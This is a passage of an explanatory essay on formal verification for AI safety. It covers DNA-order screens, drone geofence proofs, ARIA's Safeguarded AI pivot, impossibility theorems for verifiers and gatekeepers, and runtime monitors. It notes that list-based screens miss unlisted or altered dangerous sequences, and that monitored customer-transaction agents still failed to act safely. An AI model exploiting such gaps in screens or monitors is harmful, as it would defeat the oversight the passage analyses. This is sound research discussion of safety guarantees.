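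Suppose the screen compares every stretch of 50 letters in an order with a list of dangerous sequences and refuses the order if it finds a match. A proof that the software does this for every possible order is a proof about text. It does not require simulating cells, so Dickson's objection about simulations does not apply. But the proof does not cover a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list, or one that differs too much from the listed version.

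A more cautious screen could match shorter stretches, but it would soon refuse nearly everything. DNA has four letters, so there are only 4¹⁰ (about a million) different stretches of ten. A list of ten million random letters would contain almost all of them. It is therefore hard to over-approximate the dangerous sequences and still have a usable machine.

Dickson's objection is strong against the broader claim, which needs a model of how molecules cause disease. Dickson goes too far in requiring a complete simulation of the body, since setting an upper limit on a risk does not require an exact prediction. But it would still require distinguishing harmful from harmless sequences that nobody has made, and Dickson found no biological model that is close to doing this. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is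 toxic depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

The buyer must also know that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes. Dickson thinks this would take continual physical inspections. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that erases its secret keys when somebody tampers with it, which helps only if the tamper sensor works.

The claim that the drone will stay out of the airfield is narrow. Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres per second, reacts within 0.2 seconds, brakes at 5 metres per second squared or more in any permitted wind, and knows its position to within 3 metres. It travels at most 3 metres before it reacts and 22.5 metres while braking. A proof therefore succeeds if the drone triggers a stop when its measured distance from the boundary is at least 28.5 metres.

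Each of these limits comes from tests, and a motor can fail. If tests suggest that a motor fails on at most one flight in 100,000, the proof turns that figure into a limit on how often the drone enters the airfield. Dickson is right that the result is an estimate, but it's better than the one engineers would get by counting incursions alone, because the proof rules out wrong decisions by the controller as a cause, as long as the other limits hold.

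"The drone never harms anyone" is much harder, partly because harm is hard to define. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues count an event as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. Someone therefore has to choose the default before a verifier can start. Suppose the drone delivers medicine an hour late and the patient suffers. The late delivery is harmful if the default is prompt delivery, but not if the default is no delivery and the patient would then have fared even worse.

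The approach is least convincing for an AI that talks to people. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would soundly over-approximate human psychology. A model that lets a person do anything after reading a message is sound, but almost no message can be proved harmless under it. Ruling out some reactions requires evidence that people never have them. Another reader called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". That dismissal is too sweeping, since useful ones exist for the drone and the list-based screen, but the objection has no good answer yet for conversation.

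### ARIA's turn to cybersecurity

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The programme planned to demonstrate guarantees on *cyber-physical* systems, such as electricity grids, in which software interacts with physical processes.

ARIA has since changed the programme twice. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team into mathematical tools.

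ARIA then shifted the applications from cyber-physical systems to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, existing physical projects continue to their planned end, but ARIA dropped a second call for more. The original aim was to show that companies could deploy powerful AI behind a verifier, with much less risk than a general chat service. ARIA now regards as falsified the hope that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

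Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a related reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new plan of May 2026. Ammann writes that international agreement on such gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. AI's growing ability to attack software makes this work more urgent. Dalrymple also mentioned that feedback comes much faster in information technology.

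ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million for verified security software. It defines "pure cyber" as attacks that work by sending bits through wires, which excludes deceiving employees, misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers, and physical leaks such as a chip's power use. According to the call, proofs suit pure cyber because the ways to attack are bounded and people can in principle describe them all. The call estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

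The stated reasons for the shift don't include the failure of a physical world model, so the shift is not evidence that such models are impossible. But an agency has little incentive to dwell on failures when explaining its own change of course, so their absence from these documents proves little either way. The new focus fits Dickson's expectation that verification would keep working best for code, though it also means fewer attempts at the physical demonstrations that could have proved Dickson wrong.

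ARIA still intends to cover the physical world. Its *Funded projects* page describes theory teams that aim to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains, and Ammann lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. For scientific models, such as those of the climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness, although a consistent model can still be wrong about the climate.

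### What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Some researchers argue that AI verification must fail for mathematical reasons, whatever the world model. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers single cases, each with an input, the AI's output and a policy. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a case is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity.

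The theorem behind this adapts a 1974 result by Gregory Chaitin. Suppose a sound proof system could prove, for some case x, that x complies with the policy and has a complexity of more than a million bits. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves such a statement, and print the case it is about. This program might be 10,000 bits long, including about 20 bits to write the number one million. But it would print a case that supposedly requires a program longer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

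So the system can never prove both facts. It may still be able to prove that x complies, which is all a verifier needs. For example, under the corridor rule with T = 1, the robot complies if 0 ≤ v ≤ p. If p and v have a million random digits each, a verifier can compare the digits and certify every pair that complies, however complex the pair is, though it can't prove that the digits are complex. At least half of all such pairs comply, so the example also meets Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are common. Hasan's broader conclusion is therefore false for this policy.

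Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of relying on a universal verifier. This is sensible, but it would not help if the outputs had no proofs.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents another limit, and a real one: an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers of AI agents. A standard argument shows why a claim like its title holds. For any program Q, one can build an agent that runs Q and does something harmful if Q ever stops. The agent is safe if and only if Q runs forever. If a sound rulebook certified every safe agent, one could run Q while searching for the agent's certificate. Eventually either Q would stop or the certificate would turn up, so one could determine whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do.

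The word "every" matters because a gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program has to reject some safe ones. Such a gatekeeper is incomplete, like most useful verifiers, but developers don't need a certificate for every safe program, because they can choose to build one that has a proof. They can also put a monitor around a program that nobody can analyse, as with the corridor robot, so that the safety proof doesn't depend on what the program proposes.

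Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that follow from the chosen axioms. A program may run forever without harm even though the axioms do not determine whether it will. Some advocates of verification therefore err when they argue from the theorem that every safety property a system really has must have a proof. For a physical system, the axioms include the world model, so the theorem does not guarantee proofs of properties that the model does not determine.

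### When AI writes the proofs

The labor needed to write proofs used to be a good practical argument against relying on them for the safety of advanced AI. According to ARIA, verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or some 340 lines per person per year.

AI has weakened this argument considerably. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) cites a 2025 test with more than 12,000 specifications, in which general-purpose models had to write programs and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean. The verified version of zlib followed in 2026. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a small program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, although the kernel bug of July 2026 showed that the checker needs checking too.

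In that test, however, the models were given the specifications. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proof search gets easier, and wants tools that show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions in them. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). AI-written proofs make only verification much easier.

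Even if an AI could prove any true theorem about the drone within a minute, engineers would still have to test whether the drone brakes at 5 metres per second squared in the rain. When proofs are this quick, it is also more tempting to tighten the assumptions until one succeeds, since an AI can try a thousand lower values for the maximum gust in an afternoon.

Definitions take work even for purely digital systems. ARIA notes that the behaviour of a processor's instructions is typically specified only in prose, in documents hundreds of pages long, and that some ambiguities surface only when two implementations disagree. A proof about compiled code needs a formal version of such a document, and someone has to decide what the ambiguous passages mean.

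After ARIA's teams build and verify for six weeks, an independent red team spends a week trying to break the result, in case the specification or the assumptions behind the proofs are wrong.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help much with modelling and specification before superintelligence. The prediction about proofs quickly came true. The doubt is harder to judge, because AI can already draft models and rules, but it is difficult to know which drafts are right.

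Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring was the only approach in production use for AI agents, and that its guarantees cover one or a few steps. They also describe a study of agents that carry out customer transactions. A monitor stopped most of the individually unsafe actions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely.
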